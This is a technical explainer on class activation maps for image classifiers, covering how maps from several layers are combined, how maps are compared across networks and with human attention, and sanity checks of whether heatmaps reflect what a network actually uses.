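Wall and colleagues took six networks trained on ImageNet, retrained them on 933 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, and tested them on another 928, all with objects of only one class. The networks classified between 84% and 90% of the test photographs correctly. The table shows the average IoU for those photographs, with bilinear upsampling.

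| Network | Last layer | Plain mean of all layers | Winsor-CAM, best setting for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.354 | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.390 | 0.428 | 0.468 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.374 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| VGG16 | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.389 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.398 | 0.280 | 0.391 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.314 | 0.308 | 0.350 |

The plain mean had a lower IoU than the last layer in five of the six networks and a higher IoU in DenseNet121. The gaps in InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are too small to mean much, but the one in EfficientNet-B0 is large. The choice between nearest-neighbour and bicubic upsampling did not change which map had the higher IoU in any network.

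The plain mean compared better with the last layer on the other measures, beating it on centre-of-mass distance in four networks and on deletion in five, though on insertion in only two. The paper's text states that the last layer does better on distance and worse on IoU, but its table shows the opposite in most networks. One likely reason the mean did worse on IoU than on distance is that noise on all sides of an object enlarges the attention region without moving its centre much.

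### Choosing the setting with the answer in hand

Winsor-CAM's most prominent result, an IoU of 0.468 for DenseNet121 against 0.390 for Grad-CAM, comes from the last column of the table. The comparison is unfair because Winsor-CAM was scored on the best of eleven maps for each photograph, and Grad-CAM on a single map. Wall and colleagues computed the eleven maps at different values of the percentile p, compared each one with the outlined object and kept the highest IoU.

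They also chose p separately for each measure, so the IoU and the distance reported for the same photograph may come from different maps. They say the procedure simulates a user who adjusts p for each image. But a real user would have to pick the best value without the object's outline, because someone who already had the outline wouldn't need a heatmap to find the object.

With the same p for every photograph, DenseNet121's IoU was between 0.441 and 0.445, still clearly better than with the last layer alone. About half of the total gain of 0.078 comes from the plain mean, and about a fifth comes from Winsor-CAM's layer weights at the best fixed p. The remaining 0.023 comes from using the ground truth to choose p for each photograph.

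Wall and colleagues report fixed settings only for DenseNet121, which they selected because it had performed best. Winsor-CAM outperformed the last layer by 0.022 to 0.036 in ResNet50, InceptionV3, VGG16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. If choosing p for each image added as much to the lead in these networks as it did in DenseNet121, the lead at a fixed setting would be at most 0.013. In EfficientNet-B0, Winsor-CAM performed slightly worse than the last layer even with the best of eleven settings.

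The percentile seems to matter little. At p = 0, Winsor-CAM amounts to a plain mean without the layers that scored zero. Leaving out those layers raised DenseNet121's IoU from 0.428 to 0.442, and no other fixed setting exceeded 0.445. The plain mean of all layers was marginally better than every fixed setting on insertion (0.648, against a best of 0.643) and deletion (0.207, against a best of 0.208).

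The paper also compares Winsor-CAM with seven existing methods on DenseNet121. FullGrad, which uses all layers, came closest with an IoU of 0.433, and even the worst fixed setting of Winsor-CAM beat it on all four measures. LayerCAM scored 0.392, but Wall and colleagues applied it only at the last layer, without its method of merging several layers. The comparison therefore can't show whether Winsor-CAM or LayerCAM combines layers better.

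### Why DenseNet121 was the exception

DenseNet121 has four dense blocks, groups of layers in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Wall and colleagues repeated the test with the last block alone, with the last two blocks, and with the last three. They used PASCAL VOC and PolypGen, a set of endoscopy images in which people have outlined polyps. The table gives the IoU of the plain mean.

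| Layers averaged | PASCAL VOC | PolypGen |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer only | 0.390 | 0.313 |
| Last dense block | 0.425 | 0.341 |
| Last two blocks | 0.419 | 0.293 |
| Last three blocks | 0.424 | 0.273 |
| All layers | 0.428 | 0.265 |

On PASCAL VOC, the last block alone produced 0.035 of the 0.038 gain. Every layer in that block has the same 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 image, so that part of the gain can't come from the finer grids of earlier layers, although finer detail is the usual argument for combining layers.

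A more likely explanation is the structure of a DenseNet, in which each layer adds a few channels to the existing ones and the classifier uses them all. In DenseNet121, the classifier uses 1,024 channels, and only 32 of them come from the last convolution. Wall and colleagues define a layer's feature maps as the output of a single convolution, so their last-layer map omits about 97% of the channels that the classifier uses. Averaging over the block includes many of the omitted channels.

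If this is right, DenseNet121 was the exception mainly because its last-layer map was unusually incomplete. A Grad-CAM map computed from all 1,024 channels would be a better single-layer baseline, and it might close much of the gap.

On PolypGen, adding earlier blocks made the plain mean steadily worse, and the mean of all layers scored well below the last layer. Winsor-CAM's weights recovered most of this loss. Leaving out the layers with a score of zero raised the IoU from 0.265 to 0.325, and the best fixed percentile, p = 90, raised it to 0.348. That is only slightly better than the plain mean of the last block, which needs no layer scores.

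### When the measures disagree

For the PolypGen experiment, Wall and colleagues trained the same six networks on 1,329 images and tested them on 452. They kept all of a patient's images in the same split, so that a network could not score well by recognising a patient from training. The next table shows for how many of the six networks the plain mean of all layers beat the last layer on correctly classified images.

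| Measure | PASCAL VOC | PolypGen |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1 | 2 |
| Centre-of-mass distance | 4 | 2 |
| Insertion | 2 | 5 |
| Deletion | 5 | 0 |

Insertion and deletion gave nearly opposite results for the plain mean on each dataset. A researcher who reported only deletion would recommend it for everyday photographs and advise against it for polyps, while one who reported only insertion would do the reverse.

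ResNet50 on PolypGen is the most extreme case. The plain mean did much better than the last layer on insertion (0.918 against 0.734) but much worse on deletion (0.786 against 0.360), where lower is better. Both results can hold because insertion tests whether the brightest pixels are sufficient for the prediction, while deletion tests whether they are necessary. If a small part of a polyp is enough for the network, a map that highlights one part does well on insertion but poorly on deletion, because the rest of the polyp keeps the probability high after that part is removed.

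This explanation doesn't account for the last layer's good deletion score. Its attention region hardly overlapped the polyps (IoU 0.081), yet removing its brightest pixels made the probability fall much faster. Either ResNet50 relied heavily on something outside the polyps, or removing pixels disturbed the network in some other way. Wall and colleagues suspect that the tests are poorly suited to these images, because blurred patches can look like polyps. They filled the removed pixels with black instead of blurring them, since black occurs naturally at the edges of most endoscopy images, but they still consider the scores compromised.

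### Better gradients make early layers useful

Jiang and colleagues report that LayerCAM's maps were more effective and reliable for locating and outlining objects than those of existing attention methods. An independent test in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* specifically supports merging maps from different layers.

That test used VGG16 on PASCAL VOC and computed maps at the end of each of the network's five stages. For Grad-CAM, the mIoU rose from 0.10 at the first stage to 0.14 at the fourth, then jumped to 0.25 at the fifth. Adding the maps of the last three stages gave 0.23, and adding all five gave 0.22. Both sums scored much higher than any of the first four maps but lower than the last map alone.

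The result changed when the early maps used different gradients. The test included a version of Grad-CAM that sets all negative gradients to zero, as LayerCAM does, but still averages over the grid.

| Method | Last stage only | All five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.253 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | 0.262 | 0.269 |
| LayerCAM | 0.261 | 0.308 |

At the last stage, the three methods are nearly equal. With all five stages combined, LayerCAM leads Grad-CAM by 0.09. This fits the earlier explanation of why Grad-CAM's averaged gradients fail at early layers. Early layers contain useful detail, but Grad-CAM's weights largely spoil it.

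*Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* combines the layers' maps with a plain sum instead of LayerCAM's original maximum, so these figures may not exactly match what the maximum would give.

The same paper tested the methods on KSDD2, a set of photographs of industrial surfaces, some with defects. Merging five stages raised LayerCAM's mIoU from 0.205 to 0.289. Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.257 at the last stage to 0.330 with positive gradients and all five stages, and to 0.354 when the weakest fifth of the positive gradients in each feature map were also removed. The early layers helped considerably more here than on everyday photographs.

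### How many layers to add

*Multi-scale discriminative Region Discovery for Weakly-Supervised Object Localization* (Lv, Yu and colleagues, 2019) suggests that combining layers can have a sharp limit. Its method is meant to find small objects, which may barely register in the last layer. It weights each channel by the local peaks in its gradients instead of their overall average, and adds together the maps from the later stages of VGG-16. The table shows the top-1 localisation error, which here counts a box as correct only if its IoU with the marked box is above 0.5.

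| Stages added | ImageNet | CUB-200 (birds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 49.8% | 55.4% |
| Fifth and fourth | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| Fifth, fourth and third | 61.0% | 63.8% |

Adding the fourth stage's map improved the result slightly, although that map alone had an error of 66.7% on ImageNet. Adding the third stage's map as well worsened the result by about ten times as much as the fourth had improved it. Lv and colleagues observed that the sum of the three maps was still noisy, and their final method used only the last two. On PASCAL VOC, where photographs often contain several objects, using two maps instead of one raised the localisation score from 0.39 to 0.43.

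The limit applies to this way of weighting and adding the maps. LayerCAM gained from all five stages of the same architecture, so the third stage can be useful.

### Letting the last layer filter the others

Multiplication offers another way to control the noise. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*, add the Grad-CAM maps from several depths and then multiply the sum by the last map:

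M_last × (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_last)

An edge on the sofa remains only if the last map is also bright there. Their full method trains several two-class networks and averages the resulting maps, but they report results with and without the multi-layer step. In one version of the method, this step raised the mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 0.27 to 0.35 in ResNet-152 and from 0.27 to 0.33 in ResNet-101. In ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the gain was only about 0.01. In MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones, the mIoU fell from 0.25 to 0.23, and it also fell in every other version they tested.

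Part of the gain may come from squaring the last map rather than from adding early layers. The last map appears twice in the formula, so the product contains its square, which shrinks the attention region. A cell at 0.3 of the maximum drops to 0.09, below the cut-off of 0.15 that Meng and colleagues used. If the original region was too large, the shrinkage alone would raise the IoU. Cutting the last map at a higher threshold would have tested this.

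Wei, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, also multiply shallow and deep feature maps, to filter out the background and sharpen the object's boundary. They report a top-5 localisation accuracy of 93.4% on CUB-200 and 67.2% on ImageNet. But they then use the maps to train a separate segmentation network and draw the boxes around its output. The scores measure the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the multiplication contributed.

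Poly-CAM gives the late layers even more control, since its early layers can only redistribute brightness within small blocks. Englebert and colleagues compared its combined maps with maps from individual layers of VGG16 and ResNet50, using the same channel scores. Adding more layers improved the combined maps, while the maps from early layers alone had little connection to the class. These results, like LayerCAM's, suggest that early layers can add detail if something else determines which object it belongs to.

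### When extra layers add detail and when they add noise

Adding unfiltered, ordinary Grad-CAM maps from early layers produces the clearest failures. In VGG16, this lowered the overlap with objects in both Wall and colleagues' test and *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, although the two chose and merged layers differently. Methods that keep the gradient's position, or use a late map to filter the early ones, usually did better than the last layer alone.

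How much early layers help also depends on the images. These layers respond mainly to edges, so they should help most when the edges in an image belong to the target. That may be why they helped so much on KSDD2, where a defect often stands out against a fairly uniform surface. In an endoscopy image, folds and reflections also produce strong edges, while a polyp can blend into the tissue around it. Wall and colleagues likewise suggest that early features are less relevant to the task in medical images.

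As the example of the train and its tracks showed, a better outline isn't necessarily a better explanation. Most of the evidence for combining layers comes from tests of outlining or locating objects, so it is strongest for people who want to use the maps for those tasks.

For that purpose, it makes sense to start with the last stage, using all the channels the classifier reads, and keep an earlier stage only if it improves the result on outlined images. The choice of layers and settings should then stay fixed for new images. Fixing a setting in advance can work. In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, the mIoU on KSDD2 changed with the gradient cut-off in much the same way on the training and test images, so a cut-off chosen on the training images would also have suited the test images.

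## How are attention regions compared across layers, classes, networks and people?

Two heatmaps of the same photograph can differ because of the network, the target, the layer, the map method or the colour scale. A comparison can isolate the effect of one of these only if it holds the others fixed. Many published comparisons don't do this, and most are made only by eye.

### Changing one thing at a time

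A fair comparison between two networks goes roughly like this:

1. Give both networks the same image, cropped in the same way.
2. Specify the same target for both, instead of using each network's top prediction.
3. Use the same map method.
4. Match the layers, or build a combined map for each network by the same recipe.
5. Upsample both maps to the same size with the same interpolation.
6. Compare the whole maps, or cut both at the same kind of threshold and compare the regions.
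7. Repeat this for many images and set the result against chance.

To compare classes, only the target changes, and to compare layers, only the layer does.

Matching layers across networks is difficult because the tenth layer may be near the end of one network and near the start of another. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) pairs layers by group. For example, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both have four groups of blocks with the same four grid sizes, so the end of the third group in one corresponds to the end of the third group in the other. The match is only approximate, because ResNet-34 has more convolutions in each group and its cells therefore have larger receptive fields at the same grid size.

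The threshold also affects the comparison. Cutting each map at a fixed fraction of its maximum can give regions of very different sizes, since one extremely bright cell raises the cutoff and shrinks the region. Keeping the top 20% of pixels in each map gives regions of equal area. But if the ReLU has left fewer than 20% of the pixels above zero, the software fills the rest of the region with arbitrarily chosen zero-valued pixels, so a smaller percentage is safer.

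### Measures for whole maps

Let a_i and b_i be the values of two maps at pixel i, and ā and b̄ their means. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ_i (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √[ Σ_i (a_i − ā)² · Σ_i (b_i − b̄)² ]

The Pearson correlation between two maps runs from −1 to 1. Rescaling either map to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change the correlation, so it is convenient for comparing heatmaps that already have separate scales. However, a few very bright pixels can dominate it.

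Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces every value with its rank and then computes Pearson's correlation on the ranks. Stretching the values doesn't change the result as long as the pixels stay in the same order, as they do under LayerCAM's tanh. But the order of thousands of faint background pixels counts as much as the order of the bright ones.

Histogram similarity first divides each map by its sum, so that its values add up to 1, and then adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel:

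S = Σ_i min(a_i, b_i)

Identical maps score 1 and maps with no shared area score 0. A uniform background inflates the score. For example, the two-pixel maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0, but adding 1 to every value before dividing each map by its sum raises it to 0.67.

The earth mover's distance is also computed from maps that sum to 1. If one map is pictured as piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to rearrange them into the other map, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. A lower distance means the maps are more alike.

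Suppose the image is a row of six cells and the first map has all its brightness in cell 1. The table compares this map with two others, each bright in only one cell.

| Bright cell in the second map | Pearson and rank correlation | Histogram similarity | IoU | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 cell |
| Cell 6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 5 cells |

Only the earth mover's distance distinguishes a near miss from a complete miss. It is slow to compute for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 map, so it makes sense to shrink the maps first. If both maps are blurred, the other measures can also distinguish the two, but the amount of blur is another setting to report.

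### How much overlap to expect by chance

The usual measure for comparing regions is intersection over union (IoU). Whether an IoU of 0.2 is weak agreement depends on what unrelated maps would score.

Suppose two regions each contain a random fraction q of the pixels. Their expected intersection is q² of the image and their expected union is 2q − q², so the IoU is about

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

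| Pixels kept in each map | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

Real attention regions are blobs rather than scattered pixels. Two random blobs often don't overlap at all and sometimes coincide, so the overlap between a single pair of maps is weak evidence of whether they are related.

Photographs also tend to have their object near the middle. Suppose each map's 20% is a random selection from the central half of the image's area. Each region then fills 40% of that half. On average, the two regions share 16% of that half and together cover 64% of it, so the IoU is 0.25. Two networks could reach this level with nothing in common except a bias towards the centre.

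A better baseline keeps the central tendency. One way is to compare the first network's map of one photograph with the second network's map of a different photograph, for many pairs. Another is to use the average map over all the photographs in place of a network's map.

The IoU between two training runs of the same network is also a useful ceiling, because even those runs won't agree perfectly. If two different networks have an IoU of 0.30, mismatched photographs give 0.25 and two runs of one network give 0.60, then the different networks score only 0.05 above the mismatched photographs, out of a possible 0.35.

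### The Eiffel Tower at block 22

In *Combi-CAM*, Faget, Lisani and Colom (2026) compare layers in a network that guesses where a photograph was taken. Its convolutional part is an EfficientNet-B4 with 32 blocks, numbered 0 to 31. They computed a Grad-CAM map at the last layer of each block, and their method adds up all 32 maps.

The main example is an aerial photograph of Paris, which the network placed correctly with 100% confidence. The Eiffel Tower does not stand out until block 22, and it becomes less prominent in the last blocks, where the map spreads over a wider area. Someone who looked only at the usual last-layer map would see a broad patch of city and might conclude that the tower hardly mattered.

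The tower may be absent from the maps before block 22 because the network doesn't detect it until then, or because Grad-CAM can't show it. The second explanation should be taken seriously, since Rao and colleagues found Grad-CAM poor at almost every depth except near the end. Running LayerCAM or HiResCAM at the same blocks would help to distinguish between the two.

Each of these heatmaps has its own colour scale, with red for its highest value and blue for its lowest. Faget and colleagues warn that the colours therefore can't be compared between blocks, and they plot the highest value in each block's map separately. These values are largest in blocks 22 to 29 and peak at block 22. Red in block 30 stands for a much smaller number than red in block 22. Faget and colleagues infer that blocks 22 to 29 contribute more to the final decision than the last block does.

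That inference doesn't hold, because the blocks work in series. Everything block 22 detects has to pass through block 30 to affect the output, so the two blocks don't have separate shares of the decision.

A map's maximum can fall from one layer to the next even when both layers carry the same total score. Suppose the logit is 2, there are no biases, and each channel has the same gradient at every cell. If one cell carries the whole score at one layer, the map's maximum is 2. If four cells carry 0.5 each at a later layer, the maximum is 0.5, though the total is still 2. The maps in *Combi-CAM* also spread out with depth, so we would expect a lower maximum at the end even if none of the score had been lost.

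The architecture may also explain some of the rise at block 22. In the standard EfficientNet-B4, the blocks form seven stages of 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8 and 2. The sixth stage is blocks 22 to 29, and its first block halves the height and width of the grid. Grad-CAM's weights are larger on smaller grids for the same total effect on the score, here four times larger. The grid stays the same size after block 29, so it can't explain the drop there, but the wider spread might.

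The share of each map's total that falls on the tower would be a better number to plot. If the tower covers 3% of the photograph and holds 30% of a map's total, the map is ten times as concentrated there as a uniform one. This share doesn't depend on the map's scale, so it can be compared between blocks 22 and 31. But it shows only where the evidence is at each block. Finding out how much the tower matters would require covering it and checking whether the network still outputs "Paris".

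### Three towers in three cities

Faget and colleagues also compare photographs of the real Eiffel Tower and of replicas in Las Vegas and Madrid. The network located the Paris and Las Vegas photographs correctly but placed the Madrid one in Paris. They interpret the combined maps as showing that the network used both the tower and its surroundings in the Las Vegas photograph, but relied mainly on the tower in the Madrid one and so chose the city most likely to contain such a tower.

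This is plausible, and it shows how an attention map can suggest a reason for an error. But the comparison seems to change both the photograph and the target class. If each map is computed for the predicted location, the target is "Las Vegas" for the Las Vegas photograph and "Paris" for the Madrid one. The tower may be prominent in the Madrid map because it is the best evidence for Paris in any photograph. Computing the "Paris" map for all three photographs would show whether the network responds differently to the replicas. A "Madrid" map of the third would show whether the network detected any evidence for the right answer.

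All of this evidence is visual. The paper shows combined maps for five photographs (the three towers, the aerial view and a view of Sydney) and a block-by-block analysis for one. It describes Combi-CAM as more precise than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ and more comprehensive than LayerCAM, but gives no overlap score or other measurement to support this.

### Different classes and different training runs

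Training starts from random weights, so the same architecture trained twice on the same data gives two different networks. Their attention maps can differ too, so a comparison between two architectures should show a larger difference than one between two training runs of the same architecture.

Perivascular spaces are fluid-filled gaps, less than 3 mm wide, around small blood vessels in the brain. Radiologists grade how many are visible in two regions, the basal ganglia and the centrum semiovale. In *Multi-task learning for the automatic grading of enlarged perivascular space burden*, Phitidis, Whiteley and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network to predict both grades, training each kind three times. The baseline learned only the grades, the conditional network also received predicted outlines of the spaces as input, and the multi-task network learned to outline the spaces as well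 as grade them.

They then computed Grad-CAM maps of one scan for two targets, the highest grade in each region. The table summarises their descriptions of the maps and gives each network's mean average precision (higher is better) for its three runs combined.

| Network | Precision | First layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.1% | Spaces not noticeable in any run | Hard to interpret; one run highlights the basal ganglia for both targets |
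| Conditional | 60.2% | Spaces not noticeable in any run | Basal ganglia for their own target in all runs; more activation elsewhere for the other target in two runs |
| Multi-task | 64.1% | Brightest areas overlap the spaces in all runs | Basal ganglia for their own target in all runs; more activation elsewhere for the other target in all runs |

The conditional network shows why one training run isn't enough. Two of its runs shifted more activation outside the basal ganglia when the target changed to the other region, but the second run did not clearly do so. A team that had trained only the second run might have reported that the map barely changes with the target. The multi-task network gave the same pattern in all three runs, which is better evidence, though it still comes from one scan judged by eye.

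In the first layer, the multi-task network's maps highlighted spaces in both regions for both targets. Phitidis and colleagues suggest that the network might use spaces in both regions to predict each grade. But Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so it could produce the same maps, as it did with the two butterflies, even if only the spaces in one region affected the grade.

With more scans, correlations could quantify the run-to-run comparison. Three runs of each of two architectures give three pairs within each architecture and nine between them. If the average correlation is 0.6 within architectures and 0.55 between them, there is little reason to say that the architectures attend to different places.

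Another comparison uses many more images but doesn't separate the runs in this way. Sun, Dalton and colleagues (2025), in *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity*, predicted the age of 708 people from brain scans that record how closely activity elsewhere in the brain follows activity in the hippocampus. For each person, they merged LayerCAM maps from five layers. They then compared the maps from networks that used the front part of the hippocampus with those from networks that used the back part, with a paired t-test at each location in the brain and a correction for the number of tests.

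The networks predicted age about equally well, with average errors of 7.1 and 7.3 years, but the tests found clear differences between their maps. Connections to the prefrontal cortex, for example, had higher values for the front part, and connections to the precuneus had higher values for the back part. The t-tests show that these differences are consistent across people, but not that they would appear again after retraining, because the 708 people share only a handful of trained networks, one for each of the five folds of the data. Comparing two sets of networks trained on the same input would show how many statistically significant differences come from training alone.

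Sun and colleagues also overlaid the top 20% of their average attention map on the top 20% of the average connectivity map to check whether the network simply highlights strong connections. They describe the overlap from the picture. A chance baseline would be easy to add, since a fifth of one region should fall inside the other even if the maps are unrelated.

### A student that copies its teacher's maps

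Zagoruyko and Komodakis compare attention maps between networks to train a smaller "student" network from a strong "teacher". They add a term to the student's training loss that penalises differences between the two networks' maps.

Their main kind of map uses no target. At each cell, it adds up the squares of all the channels' values:

M(x, l) at (i, j) = Σ_k A_k(i, j)²

These maps need only a forward pass and show where a layer responds strongly, whatever the class. In the early layers of the networks studied, the maps were brightest where the image changes sharply. In the middle layers, they highlighted parts such as eyes and wheels, and in the last layers, whole objects.

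For each matched pair of layers, they flatten the two maps into vectors, scale each to unit length and measure the Euclidean distance d between them. This distance depends only on the cosine similarity, since d² = 2 − 2 cos. Unlike the Pearson correlation, the cosine doesn't subtract the mean, so it is close to 1 for any two nearly uniform maps. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine of 0.995 but a Pearson correlation of −1.

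Copying the maps reduced the student's classification error in each of these tests:

| Dataset | Student alone | Student copying maps | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.8% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 28.5% | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 28.2% | 27.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 30.4% | 29.3% | 26.1% |

On CIFAR-10, copying the full feature maps helped less than copying attention maps, with an error of 8.5%. Knowledge distillation, in which the student copies the teacher's softened class probabilities, did better, at 7.4%. Attention maps therefore contain some, but not all, of the teacher's information that is useful for training the student.

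The evidence that the student attends to the same places as the teacher is weaker. Zagoruyko and Komodakis show a few test images on which the student's maps look more like the teacher's after training, but they don't report how similar the maps are. The maps also aren't computed for a particular class, so even a perfect match wouldn't mean that the two networks use a region for the same class. Swapping the "cat" and "dog" weights in a network's final layer would swap its cat and dog answers without changing any of these maps.

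Copying the gradient of the training loss at the input pixels, which depends on the correct class, reduced a small network's error on CIFAR-10 from 13.5% to 12.1%. Copying the target-free maps reduced it to 11.2%. These figures come from single runs.

### What a combined map hides

Attention transfer compares each pair of layers separately. A combined map removes the need to pair layers, but it doesn't show the depth at which each network uses a region.

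Suppose two networks both identify Paris from the tower and the buildings around it. Network A responds to the tower in an early layer and to the buildings in a late one, while network B does the reverse.

| Map | Tower | Buildings | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, early layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network A, late layer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network B, early layer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network B, late layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
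| Mean of both layers, either network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The combined maps are identical, with a correlation of 1. The early maps have a correlation of −0.5, and so do the late ones.

The difference matters because a region can be important for different reasons at different depths. An early layer may respond to the tower's crisscross ironwork, and a late layer to its whole shape. Network A, but not network B, might then misclassify a photograph in which fog blurs the ironwork but leaves the outline visible. The combined maps alone would not be enough to predict this.

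Comparing only matched layers has the opposite weakness. In the example, it suggests that the networks use different regions, when they use the same two in a different order. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other solves this problem. For two networks with five stages each, this gives a table of 25 correlations. High values along the diagonal mean that the networks use the same regions at the same depth. In the example, the high values are off the diagonal, because A's early map matches B's late map and A's late map matches B's early one.

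### Do networks look where people look?

Human attention can mean where people look, which parts of an image they call informative, or which parts they need for recognition. These are different things, so there is no single human attention map to compare with a network's, and people have no layers to match with the network's layers.

In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of human attention map for the same 25 images. Three came from tasks in which participants rated how recognisable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. The other three came from existing eye-tracking data, which recorded where people looked while viewing freely, searching for an object, or searching for whatever stood out. Correlations between the six kinds of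 map ranged from 0.14 to 0.86, so the researchers also computed the main pattern the six share. According to the paper's appendix, this pattern accounts for 53% of their variation.

They used Pearson correlation to compare these maps with those of several networks. Because some methods give much grainier maps than others, they blurred each method's maps by the amount that matched best. The highest correlation with the shared human pattern was 0.71, for AlexNet, an old network, with a smoothed version of guided backpropagation. Other combinations had correlations near 0. When they chose the blur on half of the images and tested it on the rest, the range was almost the same, so fitting the blur did not create the result.

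The choice of map method explained 36% of the variation in the match with people, more than the architecture (25%) or the training data (1.5%). Whether "networks look where people look" therefore depends more on how the researcher draws the map than on which network it is. These percentages don't fully separate the factors, however. According to the appendix, the CAM-type methods read the last convolutional layer, while guided backpropagation works at the pixels, so method and layer changed together. Each map was also made for the network's top prediction, and networks trained on objects don't share a list of classes with networks trained on scenes, so their maps couldn't have had the same target.

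Langlois and colleagues also ran a timed task, in which people recognised images more easily through masks made from the networks' maps than through control masks. The highlighted regions therefore contain information that people can use, whether or not the networks relied on them.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used far more images and networks and reached a less favourable result. Their human maps come mainly from ClickMe, a game in which a player reveals parts of a photograph until a partner can recognise the object. The partner is a VGG-16 network, so the player learns what helps a network as well as what helps a person. The game covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Clicktionary, a smaller version with 200 photographs, has a human partner.

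The researchers computed the pixel gradient for each of 84 networks and its rank correlation with the human map. Maps from two random halves of the players correlate at 0.66, and the researchers divided every score by this ceiling. The best network, DenseNet121, reached 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8% of photographs correctly, reached 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match with people tended to get worse as accuracy rose. Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Clicktionary, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates it.

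The average ClickMe map, a single blob near the centre, served as a baseline. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps for individual photographs better than this one map, used unchanged for every photograph.

Some of the mismatch may come from the pixel gradient rather than from the networks. Fel and colleagues describe blurring the maps only for display, and noise in the background affects a rank correlation. Some of that noise comes from the architecture, such as the checkerboards from max pooling. If newer networks have noisier gradients, they would score worse even if they used the same regions as older ones. Repeating the comparison with blurred maps, or with a CAM-type method, would test this. The high correlations in *Passive Attention* depended on blur, though the two studies also differ in almost every other way.

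A stronger argument that the difference is real comes from an experiment by Fel and colleagues, who trained four networks with an extra term that penalises differences between the network's gradient map and the human one, at several levels of blur. For a vision transformer, the match on separate test photographs rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. The better match is unsurprising, since the network was trained for it. But Fel and colleagues also showed people and networks photographs with only part of the important area visible, and asked whether each contained an animal. As more of the area became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in a more human way than the original's did, although the extra training hadn't required this.

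## Can a map highlight regions that the network did not use?

Yes, a map can highlight regions that the network did not use. In a network built so that it could not use the bottom of an image, most CAM-type maps still highlighted objects there. Researchers have also changed maps almost at will while the predictions stayed nearly the same.

These results matter because people use heatmaps as evidence of what a network relies on. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained a small network to recognise crop diseases and concluded from Grad-CAM maps that its predictions depend on diseased parts of the plant rather than on the background. That may well be true, but the maps support it only if Grad-CAM neither highlights lesions that the network ignores nor leaves out background that it uses.

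### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They reset its weights to random values in 17 steps, working from the output down to the input, and compared the maps with the originals after each step. They also reset single layers, leaving the others trained, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

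| Method | Effect of resetting the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | The map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | The map hardly changes | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, input times gradient | The object stays visible, but the signs change | Depends on the measure |

Guided backpropagation is ordinary backpropagation except that it sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Its map of a bird looked much the same when every weight in the network was random.

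Input times gradient gives mixed results because it multiplies the gradient by the image. Even a random gradient produces a speckled copy of the image, and for a digit on a black background, the product is zero outside the digit. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the map's values, but much more slowly when they took absolute values.

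In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although the networks had learned nothing general about digits.

The methods that failed produce maps much like those of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The architecture can partly explain this. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The set of active ReLUs is the same throughout an evenly coloured area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the weights are random.

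Grad-CAM passed the test, but on one measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps of Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. SSIM compares two images patch by patch, so smooth heatmaps may score as similar even when they highlight different places.

Even fully passing the test would not show that a map is faithful. The test requires only that the map depend on the network's weights, and Grad-CAM's map does because it weights channels by gradients that pass through the upper layers. A method that used the network's weights to generate random specks would pass too. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) says these tests assess an explanation's faithfulness, which is too strong, because they can detect a map that does not depend on the network's weights but not one that highlights the wrong region.

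### Is the randomisation test fair?

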